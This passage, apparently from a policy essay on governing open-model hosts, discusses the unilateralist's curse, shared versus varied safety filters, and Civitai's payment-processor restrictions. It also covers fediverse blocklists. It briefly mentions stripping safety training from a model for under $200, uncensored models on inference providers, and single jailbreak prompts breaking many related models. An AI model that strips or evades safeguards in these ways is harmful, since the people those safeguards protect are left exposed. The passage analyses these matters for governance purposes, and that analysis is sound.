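where F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x. Take a harmful action with V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The group errs because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome.

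People who know they are in this position can correct for it by demanding a larger apparent benefit before they act. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two people and 1 for four. They can also share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing law.

The curse fits the release of weights quite well, because several developers often build models with similar abilities at about the same time. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. If one developer releases its weights, the others' caution achieves much less. The release also cannot be undone, according to the *International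 AI Safety Report* (2025).

That edition of the report also describes broad agreement that an open release should be judged by its "marginal" risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. This is sensible for assessing a single release, but it can make the curse worse. Once the most optimistic developer has released a model, the next can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk. Commercial motives may also encourage release, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the curse would affect AI firms even if they were purely altruistic.

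Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse fits hosting less well. It assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but a loose filter does more damage at a provider with a million customers than on a hobbyist's desktop. A host can also tighten its rules the next day, and Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when people can undo an action, though they may still waste effort and discover the damage too late. Most importantly, the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A fraudster who runs an AI model stripped of its safeguards is pursuing private gain, so better evidence about the public interest would not change the decision.

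The unilateralist's curse applies more fully when a host publishes something that others can copy. Uploading a model with its safeguards removed releases its weights, and far more people can do this than can train a frontier model. Giving a user the last missing piece of a weapon design is as hard to undo as releasing weights.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, objects that independent action has usually done more good than harm. It cites people such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people who want caution should point to specific dangers instead of a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history overall. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that the curse can be real even if other pressures have made people too timid. The objection has some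 force for hosts, because a more permissive model was useful to the victim of the attack on Hugging Face when American models refused to analyse malicious code from it.

The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. When every member must agree, one member can block the whole group, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. If a safety agreement took effect only after every host had signed it, the most sceptical host could block it.

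### The case for varied rules

If all hosts adopted one filter, a person it wrongly refused would be refused everywhere. Critics of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, have made this complaint about hiring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, largely reject it in that setting. If 90 firms each have one vacancy and there are 100 candidates, 10 people will be out of work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though a shared algorithm may change which 10.

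Hosting is different because giving one customer access does not usually prevent another from having it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people in a case such as film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. By the same reasoning, a shared filter that blocked all discussion of self-harm could leave every psychiatric clinic without help. If hosts' rules varied, a clinic might find a host that suits it.

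Variety in hosts' rules can also help people find out which rules work. Hedden and Raghavan simulate a choice between two options of unknown quality. Everyone picks the option with the better record so far, so a good option that starts badly may never be tried again. Collectively, separate groups that see only their own results find the better option more often than one group that shares all its results. Hosts that allow different amounts of detail about drug doses, for example, could produce similar evidence. But somebody has to collect and compare the results, and hosts usually keep their logs private.

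A shared system can sometimes capture this benefit too. In a simulated hiring market, Hedden and Raghavan combined all the firms' initial information in one shared system. It chose better candidates than the independent firms did and was about as good at revealing who the best candidates were. The equivalent for hosts would be a common filter built from the experience of many different hosts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which Raghavan co-wrote, shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate in each individual case. Hedden and Raghavan's later paper finds this loss modest when firms are free to seek their own information.

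Variety among hosts is useful only if they make different mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data consistently tended to fail the same people. Results for systems built on the same model were mixed and depended on how each user had adapted it. Hosts that share weights may therefore still make different mistakes if their fine-tuning differs.

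A shared weakness also means an attacker needs fewer distinct attacks to break many models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this as the fewest distinct attacks that would break a given share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. For 85% coverage of 20 models, the score is 0.05 if one prompt breaks 17 of them and 0.85 if each of the 17 needs its own prompt. In an experiment with image classifiers, training 20 varied models on labels from one shared "teacher" reduced the number of attacks needed, though each model alone was about as easy to break as before. Groups of language models trained on a common parent's outputs also had lower estimated scores than the groups they came from.

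When a harm needs only one success, differences between hosts' filters can help the attacker. Suppose that ten hosts each use a different filter and that a trick has an independent 10% chance of beating each one. The trick then has a 65% chance of working on at least one host. If all ten hosts use the same filter, that chance falls to 10%, but a trick that works beats all ten. The average number of hosts beaten is one either way, so the expected damage from spam is about the same, although a shared filter makes it come in larger bursts. The shared filter is much safer against a catastrophic request because the attacker is less likely to succeed even once.

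Hosts could also run both a shared filter and their own. If the two fail independently, a trick must beat the shared filter and at least one of the ten local ones, which happens about 6.5% of the time. But harmless requests must also pass both filters. If each filter wrongly refuses 5% of a clinic's requests, together they wrongly refuse nearly 10%. Hosts therefore have a reason to limit the shared filter to the few requests for which one success could be catastrophic. Some virologists would trigger that filter, but few clinics or novelists would.

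## Do hosts loosen their rules to win users?

A host's strict rules achieve much less when users can easily leave for a permissive host. This is displacement, in which users or models move from a host that tightens its rules to one that has not. The damage would be greater in a race to the bottom, in which hosts loosen their own rules to keep users or win them back from looser rivals. People often take proof of displacement as proof of a race, but users can move between hosts for years without any host relaxing a rule.

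Displacement of models is fairly easy to show, because identical files on two sites have the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. To show displacement of users, a researcher would need user counts at both hosts before and after the rule change, and some reason to think that people left because of the rules rather than prices or a broken payment page.

A race to loosen rules is harder to show. It requires evidence that a host loosened its rules because it had lost users to a looser rival or feared it would. A host that was permissive from the start does not count. Some of the effect may also be hidden, because a host that considers a stricter rule but drops it for fear of losing users has no reason to announce it.

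The best-documented case involves sites that share image models. Models moved elsewhere after one site banned them, but a close rival that could have gained from looser rules tightened its own. The clearest sign of loosening comes from a developer rather than a host, and that evidence is indirect.

### Theories of competition between rule-makers

Most of the theory is about governments. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best. In his model this gives people what they want at the lowest cost, but only if they can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. A town's decisions must also not affect its neighbours.

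Hosts of open models meet the first of these conditions better than towns do, since switching may take only a new account and a few changed lines of code. But they often fail the last one. A psychiatric clinic and a crime novelist can each choose a host that suits them without harming anyone else, but a fraudster who does the same harms people who are not customers of any host.

The best-known dispute about races to the bottom concerns American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and many large ones choose Delaware. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware had attracted them with laws that favoured managers over shareholders, and that other states had lowered their standards to compete. Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in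 a company incorporated in a state that let managers exploit them. Managers who need to raise money would therefore prefer laws that protect shareholders, he argued, and competition between states would improve the law.

Cary and Winter agreed that companies move but disagreed about how this affects the rules. The answer depends on whether people harmed by bad rules can penalize the rule-maker's customers. In Winter's account, shareholders can do so through the share price. Similarly, a business that buys access to an AI model can leave a host that leaks its data. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image made on the host's machines has no such power, because she was never a customer. Someone else, such as a court or a supplier, would have to penalize the host.

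In the 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described a case in which standards rose, which he called the "California effect". California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers complied because they did not want to lose such a large market. Once they had designed cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. The effect depends on a market too valuable to abandon, and it spreads furthest when making one version for everybody is cheaper than making two.

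### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a hub for image and video models, and also a host, because it runs many of them for its users. It had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). The paper studied Civitai's "bounties", in which users offer payment for a custom image or model. Most bounties were for a LoRA, a small add-on file that steers a model towards something it does not readily produce, such as a particular person's face.

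Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for depictions of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. Civitai banned such bounties in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found them on the site when they wrote their paper.

Stronger pressure came from payment processors, which handle card payments for websites. Civitai (2025) says that in January 2025 processors told it to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried partial measures first. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find.

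These changes did not satisfy the processor. Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it would lose card payments that Friday, and the processor then pulled out a day early. Some users asked why Civitai did not restore the old rules, since the new ones had failed to keep the processor. Civitai answered that specialist processors would not begin talks without the new rules.

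On 22 May, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. The ban covered harmless pictures too, including fan art of film characters such as Indiana Jones. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the main reason was that prospective payment partners required the change that week. The update also cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against sharing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier.

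Users had begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month. Civitai briefly left the banned files available to their uploaders, and the archivers sped up their work. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's content policy forbade these models, but some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

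Tensor.Art, a rival with nearly the same features as Civitai, was another obvious alternative. But in July 2025 it announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art too blamed payment processors.

Civitai looked for ways to keep both its adult content and its income. It tried gift cards and cryptocurrency, but the number of users buying its on-site currency fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October it turned Civitai Green, which had been a filtered view of the main site, into a separate safe-for-work service that accepted card payments through Stripe. Civitai promised at the time that the main site would keep its freer rules.

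That promise lasted about six months. In April 2026 Civitai made its main site safe-for-work and moved mature content to a second site, largely because of payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Both sites were still running in November 2026. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) describes a feature that gives one model a separate title, description and cover on each site. Civitai checks the main site's listing for mature content, but people download the same files from both sites.

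### Displacement, a race or a chokepoint?

Civitai's ban clearly displaced some models, since the same files reappeared on Hugging Face, but most may not have moved there. Earlier research cited by Ghosh and colleagues had found nearly 35,000 downloadable models on Civitai for making deepfakes of identifiable people, and the 5,000 re-uploads are about one-seventh of that number. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different dates and methods. Other copies may have gone to private archives or less visible sites, and people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

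The evidence that users moved is weaker. The number of buyers fell by 53%, but Civitai had lost card payments, so many people who were happy to stay may have found it too much trouble to pay. *Beyond the Peak*, an article posted on Civitai in July 2025, reports a measure that does not depend on purchases: users published 12% fewer generations in the first four days of July than the average for the same days of the previous four months. Four days is a small sample, and one of them was an American public holiday. There seems to be no public count of how many people moved to Tensor.Art.

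Tensor.Art is poor evidence of a race to the bottom. It had an unusually good opportunity to win customers by staying permissive, but it tightened its rules within two months of Civitai's ban. The restriction was supposed to be temporary, but Kamachee and colleagues left Tensor.Art out of their May 2026 search of model sites because it was actively moderating its content.

Much the same happened outside AI. Many creators of adult videos moved to the subscription site Fansly after its rival OnlyFans announced a ban on sexual content. Fansly later restricted several kinds of content and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*.

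A better explanation is that payment processors acted as a chokepoint, a service that can impose rules on many hosts because they depend on it. Banks mattered in the history of spam for a similar reason. A site that takes in the users and content its rival turned away may also attract the processors' attention. Standards then rise one site at a time, and a permissive host's advantage may not last long.

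Hosts have an incentive to exaggerate this pressure, because blaming a card company deflects users' anger. The new laws also make it hard to say how much the processors achieved alone. But Civitai tightened its rules in April, before the Take It Down Act became law, and in May it acted to meet a deadline set by its payment partners. Its loss of income also makes payment pressure a believable explanation. If buyers all spend about the same, complying with the ultimatum would have cost Civitai less than refusing, unless complying drove away more than half of its buyers.

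Pressure from the card companies did not produce a single standard, even within one company. Civitai could satisfy the card companies on one site and keep its mature content on another because a website can offer the same files through two storefronts quite cheaply, while a carmaker has to redesign its cars to sell two versions. Vogel's California effect is likely to be weaker for software in general, wherever a host can separate the customers who need strict rules from those who don't.

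Payment companies also have their own reasons for objecting to content. The ultimatum, as Civitai describes it, concerned all adult material, including lawful pictures of imaginary people. The case is no evidence that payment companies would notice a language model that writes convincing phishing emails or explains how to grow a pathogen. And a self-hoster who downloads a free model makes no payment that could be blocked.

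The written rules may not be the best measure either. Civitai marks some requests for images of real people with a notice that only non-sexual images are allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but only 58% of the explicit ones. The second figure is imprecise because there were only 24 explicit requests. Still, a host that wanted to keep its users could publish strict rules and enforce them loosely, and a researcher who compared only the policies would miss this. Ghosh and colleagues leave open whether the stricter rules of May 2025 changed behaviour or only the wording.

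### A developer that seems to have loosened

Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, is the closest example of a race to the bottom. It trained the first versions, released in 2022, on loosely filtered internet data that included pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, it removed adult images from the training data. Users complained that the new model was bad at depicting nudity and celebrities and at imitating artists' styles, and some said people had abandoned it for that reason. In July 2023 the company released a successor, SDXL, which people used heavily for explicit images.

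Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three explicit terms and found only 128 results for version 2, compared with at least 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL. They conclude that Stability AI appears to have resumed training on adult content after the backlash. The company does not say in its technical report on SDXL whether it did, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or the community's preferences may also have contributed to the difference.

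Stability AI's version 2.0 may have been competing partly with the company's own looser version 1. Anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using version 1. A company that sells access to a closed model can retire the old version when it introduces a stricter one, but a developer of open models has to persuade people to switch. This gives the developer a reason to loosen its safeguards even if no other company competes with it.

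Stability AI later moved in the opposite direction, changing its acceptable use policy in July 2025 to prohibit sexually explicit content. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). The new policy had no technical effect on copies people already had, but it worked on Civitai because Civitai is a visible company that had decided to comply. By October 2026 Civitai was also labelling other base models "SFW only" on its mature site if their licences did not allow sexually explicit content.

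### Language models

No case involving language-model hosts is as well documented as Civitai's. The most useful figure is still from October 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter.

Cost is unlikely to be the reason. The study cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, and thousands of ready-made copies were free to download. Any provider that wanted to attract customers with a model that never refuses could have offered one within days. The providers on OpenRouter either thought it too risky or expected few customers to pay for it.

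Self-hosting may explain why demand was low. More than half of the modified models in the study came in a file format designed for ordinary computers, so people could often run them at home, privately and without paying a provider. This gives commercial hosts less incentive to loosen their rules. The same would not be true of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few people can run themselves. If language-model hosts start competing by loosening their rules, they may well start with models of that size, because a permissive host would be offering something its customers could not get at home.

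The OpenRouter count is limited evidence of caution because it covers only deliberately altered models, and a provider can also be permissive by running the original weights with no filter. Fireworks adds no restrictions of its own to text models, and there is no public evidence on whether competition led it to that policy. A count from one day also cannot show whether hosts are becoming stricter or looser. Some small services now advertise uncensored models, and one accepts payment by card. These services show that a market for permissive hosting exists and that payment companies do not block all of it, but this would be a race only if established hosts loosened their rules in response.

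Public announcements are an unreliable guide to whether hosts have loosened their rules. Civitai and Tensor.Art explained their stricter rules because users would notice that their models had disappeared. A provider that raises a filter's threshold from medium to high, so that it blocks less, has no similar reason to tell anyone. The absence of hosts saying they loosened their rules to win users is therefore only modest evidence that none has. Testing the same model on the same hosts regularly over several months would provide much better evidence.

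### What pushes rules up and down

Corporate customers are probably the strongest commercial reason for language-model hosts to be cautious. A bank with a public chatbot does not want it to produce hate speech, and may choose a host partly for its filters. Microsoft filters most of the models in its catalogue by default, which suits such customers. Civitai also found moderation commercially useful when it reapplied for card payments. Its *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) calls moderation "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center", because partners could see how much control the company had over content. This is close to Winter's argument, since stricter rules helped a host gain access to something it needed.

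Legal liability has a similar effect on companies that a court can reach. The Take It Down Act gave Civitai a reason to act regardless of what its customers wanted or its rivals allowed. The law also reduces a permissive rival's advantage, as long as it applies to that rival too.

Bad publicity can get hosts to add safeguards quickly, though the results are uneven. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an earlier case involving OctoML, which then generated images for Civitai's users. After 404 Media reported that OctoML executives believed some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography", the two companies introduced new safeguards.

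A scandal over Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, led to a much weaker response. Researchers had found that Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. In January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. Lawmakers and victims called this insulting and ineffective (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

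Price competition, however, gives hosts a reason to drop safety filters. A filter is another program to run, so it adds some cost and delay to each request, and customers who route their requests to the cheapest provider may never notice that it is missing. Li and colleagues found that choosing among providers could cut one set of bills by more than a third, which gives providers a strong incentive to reduce costs. But no study has shown that they do so by dropping safety checks, and the price differences could easily come from hardware, compression or discounts.

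Privacy promises can make it harder for a host to detect misuse. A host that keeps no record of its customers' requests can still filter each one as it arrives, but it will struggle to recognise someone who spreads a harmful project over many harmless-looking questions. Competing for respectable customers such as law firms and hospitals can therefore weaken a host's ability to detect misuse, even though these customers would otherwise push it towards caution.

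Wrongful refusals, such as those Hugging Face met while investigating the attack on its systems, are a host's most defensible reason to loosen its rules. A host that relaxes a filter after complaints about such refusals may be correcting a mistake, even if it also wins customers. To distinguish this from weakening safety rules to compete for users, a researcher would have to measure how often the host answers harmful requests as well as how often it refuses legitimate ones. A better filter can reduce both, while a host that simply gives in to users will also answer more dangerous requests.

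Hosts face these pressures to different degrees. A provider with corporate customers, a card processor and a known address faces most of the pressures to tighten its rules, while a small service that takes cryptocurrency faces few of them. Hosts will most likely sort themselves into strict and permissive groups, much as Tiebout's towns do, rather than all move towards the loosest rules.

In October 2025, Civitai proposed taking this separation much further by having thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, each with its own rules, connected through open protocols. Its stated aim was that no payment processor, government "or any other gatekeeper" could shut them down.

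## What happened when social media servers blocked one another?

Civitai's proposal for thousands of connected communities resembles the fediverse, a collection of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol called ActivityPub. A user has an account on one server but can follow and reply to people on others, much as a Gmail user can email someone at a university. The most popular fediverse software is Mastodon, which works much like Twitter. The German developer Eugen Rochko created it in 2016, and anyone can install it.

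Administrators set the rules for their own servers. The non-profit that develops Mastodon has no technical means of suspending a server or banning a user (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025, *Labour pains*). It is in a similar position to a developer that has published a model's weights. The servers range from one-person projects to mastodon.social, which had 1.8 million registered accounts in February 2024, about a fifth of Mastodon's total.

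Many servers forbid the same things, such as racism and sexism, but they disagree about much else. Some expect users to hide political posts behind a content warning. Moderators of Brazilian, Uruguayan and Iranian servers told Spencer-Smith and Tomaz that they did not enforce this custom, and one called it "a thing of people from the North". On some servers that did enforce it, Black users received warnings for not hiding their posts about racism.

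### From a warning label to a full block

Administrators fully control their own servers but no others. If someone on another server harasses local users, an administrator can report the posts to that server's administrator, who may not act. The main alternative is to restrict what the other server can send.

On Mastodon, an administrator can silence a server, which makes its posts less visible but still lets local users follow accounts there. Todon.nl, one of the larger servers, silenced Switter.at because Switter's users often failed to mark images as sensitive. Pleroma, a lighter program that exchanges posts with Mastodon, has more detailed controls. Its administrators can strip the pictures and videos from another server's posts, label them as unsuitable for work, or reject any post that mentions too many people.

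Defederation, the most severe measure, stops two servers from exchanging messages. On Mastodon, users on each server also lose their followers on the other. The blocked server stays online and can still exchange posts with every server that has not blocked it.

Administrators who restrict other servers usually block them entirely. Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, identified 1,534 Pleroma servers and collected data from 1,298 of them between December 2020 and April 2021. Full blocks made up 63% of the restrictions they counted. Pleroma servers had blocked 1,200 servers in all, but 87% of those had fewer than ten blocks against them. Blocked servers did not tend to retaliate. The Pleroma server with the most blocks against it, freespeechextremist.com, had been blocked 97 times and had blocked no other servers.

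A full block also cuts off people who have done nothing wrong. Hassan and colleagues scored posts by about 1,600 users of blocked servers with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, profane or sexually explicit. They classed 95.8% of these users as harmless.

That figure probably overstates the number of innocent people, because a user counted as harmful only if the average score across all their posts was at least 0.8 out of 1. Someone who posted one threat among a hundred harmless posts would have counted as harmless. Perspective also scores only text, while much of the sexual material on the blocked servers was in images. Still, 86.4% of users counted as harmless even with the threshold at 0.5, so a typical block probably affects many people who did nothing to cause it.

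### What a block does to each side

An administrator who blocks another server may worry about driving away local users who have friends there. In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) looked for this effect in 214 blocks on Mastodon and Pleroma, using data from April 2021 to May 2022. They studied people who had replied to someone on the other server in the three months before the block and so stood to lose a contact. Their final sample had 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking ones.

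Nobody assigned the blocks at random, so the researchers paired each account with a similar one that had not been through a block. They then compared how much each group's posting changed over the 91 days before and after. In its simplest form, this "difference-in-differences" method estimates the effect as

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the activity of the affected accounts, B is the activity of the comparison accounts, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the block. The subtraction removes changes that affect both groups, such as a general decline in posting.

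On blocked servers, the model's estimated posting rate for a typical account fell about 21%, from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after. Blocking had no clear effect on posting on the servers that did the blocking. The median account there wrote 54.5 fewer posts in the period after the block than in the period before it, but the median comparison account wrote 53.5 fewer.

These estimates are imprecise. Converted into percentages, the 95% interval runs from a 31% fall to an 11% fall in activity for blocked servers, and from a 22% fall to a 7% rise for blocking servers. The study is therefore good evidence that a block reduces activity on the blocked server, but it cannot rule out a sizeable loss on the blocking server.

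Colglazier and colleagues also used Perspective to measure the toxicity of posts and found no detectable change on either side. Blocked users posted less, and the researchers suggest this was because those users had lost part of their audience. They did not test this explanation, and some users may have moved to other servers. The study also excluded anyone who had been through blocks on more than one day, so it provides little evidence about a server that hundreds of others cut off over weeks or months.

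### How the fediverse isolated Gab

Other servers blocked Gab, a social network that promoted far-right and white supremacist content, when it moved to a modified version of Mastodon in July 2019. Apple and Google did not carry Gab's own app, but after the move its users could try to connect through apps made for Mastodon. Mastodon's developers publicly opposed the move but could not prevent it, because the software's licence allows anyone to use and change the code.

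The administrators of other servers had more power. Many major servers defederated from Gab, and people used hashtags to coordinate the blocking. In Hassan and colleagues' data, collected about a year and a half later, Gab was still the server blocked by the most Pleroma servers.

Spencer-Smith and Tomaz count this as effective self-regulation. It required no central authority, and each server could decide whether to take part. But Gab kept its website, its users and its rules. The blocks protected people on other servers from Gab's posts, though Gab's users could still write posts and read one another's.

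Gab was also fairly easy to isolate. It was already notorious when it arrived, and its users had had little time to make friends on other servers, so most administrators lost little by blocking it. Popular servers are much harder to isolate. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, interviewed 12 people, most of them owners or moderators of Mastodon servers. Two wanted to block large servers such as mastodon.social, which they considered poorly moderated, but doing so would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people.

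### Who decides what goes on a shared blocklist?

Most administrators cannot check thousands of servers themselves, and blocked harassers can quickly return under a new name. One person told Gehl (*Fediverse Blocklists*, 2025) that setting up a cheap new server takes about 20 minutes. Two users, Marcia X and Ginger, created the hashtag #FediBlock so people could warn one another about harassment. Others began compiling blocklists, which administrators have been able to upload to Mastodon since early 2023.

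In a survey covering 184 services and communities, 58% used blocklists in 2025, up from 50% the year before, according to IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026). IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety) is a non-profit that supports the fediverse's mostly volunteer moderators and publishes its own blocklists.

Most well-known blocklists are based on a count of other servers' blocks. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023) describes one called Gardenfence, which includes a server if six of the list's seven sources have blocked it. A developer known as Seirdy requires blocks from 15 of 27 sources, then edits the resulting list by hand. IFTAS now publishes its main list, CARIAD, in versions with thresholds of 51%, 66% and 80%, so administrators can choose how much agreement to require.

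Counting blocks reduces the influence of any one person's prejudices, but only if the sources make their decisions independently. If five of Gardenfence's sources had copied their blocks from a sixth, one person's decision would be enough to put a server on the list. Outsiders would find such copying hard to detect, because several list makers do not name their sources and most servers keep their own blocks private. Of the 1,807 Mastodon servers that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues examined, 364 published their blocklists and only 169 gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, followed by harassment.

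Mistaken listings do get through. An early blocklist by the developer Oliphant drew on a one-person server whose owner had blocked other servers for personal reasons, including discomfort with discussions of sex and romance. One version of the list therefore included a server that welcomed such discussions. That server's administrator complained that listings like this could harm queer communities.

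A count can also miss servers that mainly harass minorities, if the administrators of the big servers have not noticed them or do not mind. IFTAS warns that CARIAD does not protect LGBTQ people, ethnic minorities or other marginalised groups. The Bad Space, a rival list, is meant to fill this gap by using sources from those communities. Its developer, Ro, told Gehl that critics often ask "who are you who gets to decide who goes on that list?"

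A server that wants to get off a blocklist usually has to persuade the people who blocked it. Oliphant advises administrators to make amends with the source servers one at a time, because each one that lifts its block lowers the count. The Bad Space has an appeal form, and its members interview the administrator before they vote. IFTAS charges nothing for removal and typically handles requests within three business days, but a server stays on CARIAD as long as enough of its source servers block it.

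Even a successful appeal may not restore every connection, because an administrator who downloaded the list as a file keeps the old version. One who subscribes to updates can receive the correction automatically. This is one reason Jaz-Michael King, the founder of IFTAS, wants automatic removals. King told Gehl that "blocklists are a terrible tool" but that moderators have few others.

Administrators weigh these errors differently. One person told Zhang, Hwang and colleagues that a mistaken block causes "some temporary loss of communication", and that this is better than letting harassment through. Another did not want to use "someone else's moral judgment" to block a whole community. People who run small servers often have no time to investigate each case, and IFTAS reports that they feel forced to adopt blocklists they cannot check.

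### The safety service that ran out of money

Blocklists work best against servers that are bad as a whole and are less useful when illegal material appears on a large server that nobody wants to block. In July 2023, David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a scan of about 325,000 posts from large Mastodon servers. In two days they found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse. Their software could recognise only images whose digital fingerprints were already in a database, so the true number may have been higher.

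Large social media companies run such checks themselves, but a volunteer with a small server may have neither the software nor the legal advice. IFTAS built a shared service for these volunteers. Servers that opted in could have incoming images checked against known abuse material, and IFTAS would make the reports that American law requires. More than 50 servers signed up during the early rollout, according to Fediverse Report's *Last Week in Fediverse*.

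The technology alone cost more than $60,000 a year, according to IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*. Legal advice and human review would have cost much more, and IFTAS's planned budget, including the service, was $1.2 million. Its fundraising in 2024 brought in just under $10,000. If 50 servers had split the technology bill equally, each would have paid about $1,200 a year. Nearly half of the respondents to IFTAS's later survey ran communities with fewer than 100 accounts.

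IFTAS closed the scanning service and several others that March (IFTAS, 2025). It also stopped developing FediCheck, a tool that kept servers' blocklists up to date. The cuts left it with enough money for at least another year, but by January 2026 it was describing itself as "critically underfunded", with one unpaid full-time worker. It has continued to maintain its blocklists. In July 2026 it announced that it was replacing the CARIAD website with files that administrators can download or subscribe to (IFTAS, *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition*, 2026).

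Independent hosts of AI models could have the same trouble funding a shared safety service. Inference providers have paying customers and could probably afford one, but many self-hosters have no income from their models and little reason to contribute. A free service for them would need a sponsor, and IFTAS approached dozens of foundations and hundreds of companies and charities without securing lasting support.

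### Would the same method work on model hosts?

Defederation protects the users of the blocking server and deprives the blocked server of part of its audience. Both effects depend on servers exchanging messages that their users want to receive. Hosts of open models exchange nothing. Two companies that run Kimi K3.1 Pro can download the same weights and serve their own customers without contacting each other. A permissive host shunned by all the others would still have the model, its machines and its customers.

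Shunning a permissive host also wouldn't protect people from what its model is used to do. On social media, a harassing post has to pass through the victim's own server, which can refuse it. But a phishing message written with a permissive host's model arrives by email or text, so other model hosts can't stop it. Defederation has a similar weakness against child abuse images. A server can refuse to receive them, but that doesn't protect the children in them while other people keep sharing them.

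A shared blocklist could still be useful to a hospital that wants to know which inference providers answer dangerous requests. But fraudsters could use the same list to find permissive hosts, which could increase displacement. Fediverse blocklists carry some of this risk, since extremists can use them to find like-minded people. However, an extremist who joins a widely blocked server loses much of the audience, while a fraudster loses nothing by moving to a permissive model host.

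Pressure on model hosts is more likely to come from companies that many hosts depend on, such as model hubs, routing marketplaces and the payment companies that got Civitai to change its rules, than from other hosts. This pressure works because the host could lose something it needs, as a blocked social media server does. But only a few companies decide whether to apply it, while on social media thousands of administrators each decide for their own server.

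The connected communities Civitai plans would be more like the fediverse if they exchanged models or posts. One community could then refuse another's uploads, and the blocked community would lose part of its audience. But it could still run every model it had already downloaded, just as Gab could keep running Mastodon's software.

Another close parallel would arise when AI agents run by different hosts deal with one another. Suppose a customer's agent on one host tries to book a repair with a garage's agent on another. If agents from the first host often make fraudulent bookings, the garage could refuse every agent from that host. This would protect the garage directly. It would also deprive the host's customers of a service they want, giving the host a commercial reason to control its agents. The garage would need a reliable way to tell which host an agent came from, such as a digital signature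 on its messages.

Blocks between agents' hosts would probably cause some of the same problems as defederation. Honest customers would lose access along with the fraudsters, and the garage might be reluctant to block a host that supplied half its bookings. A block also wouldn't stop a model from giving its own user harmful answers in private, because no other host takes part in that conversation.

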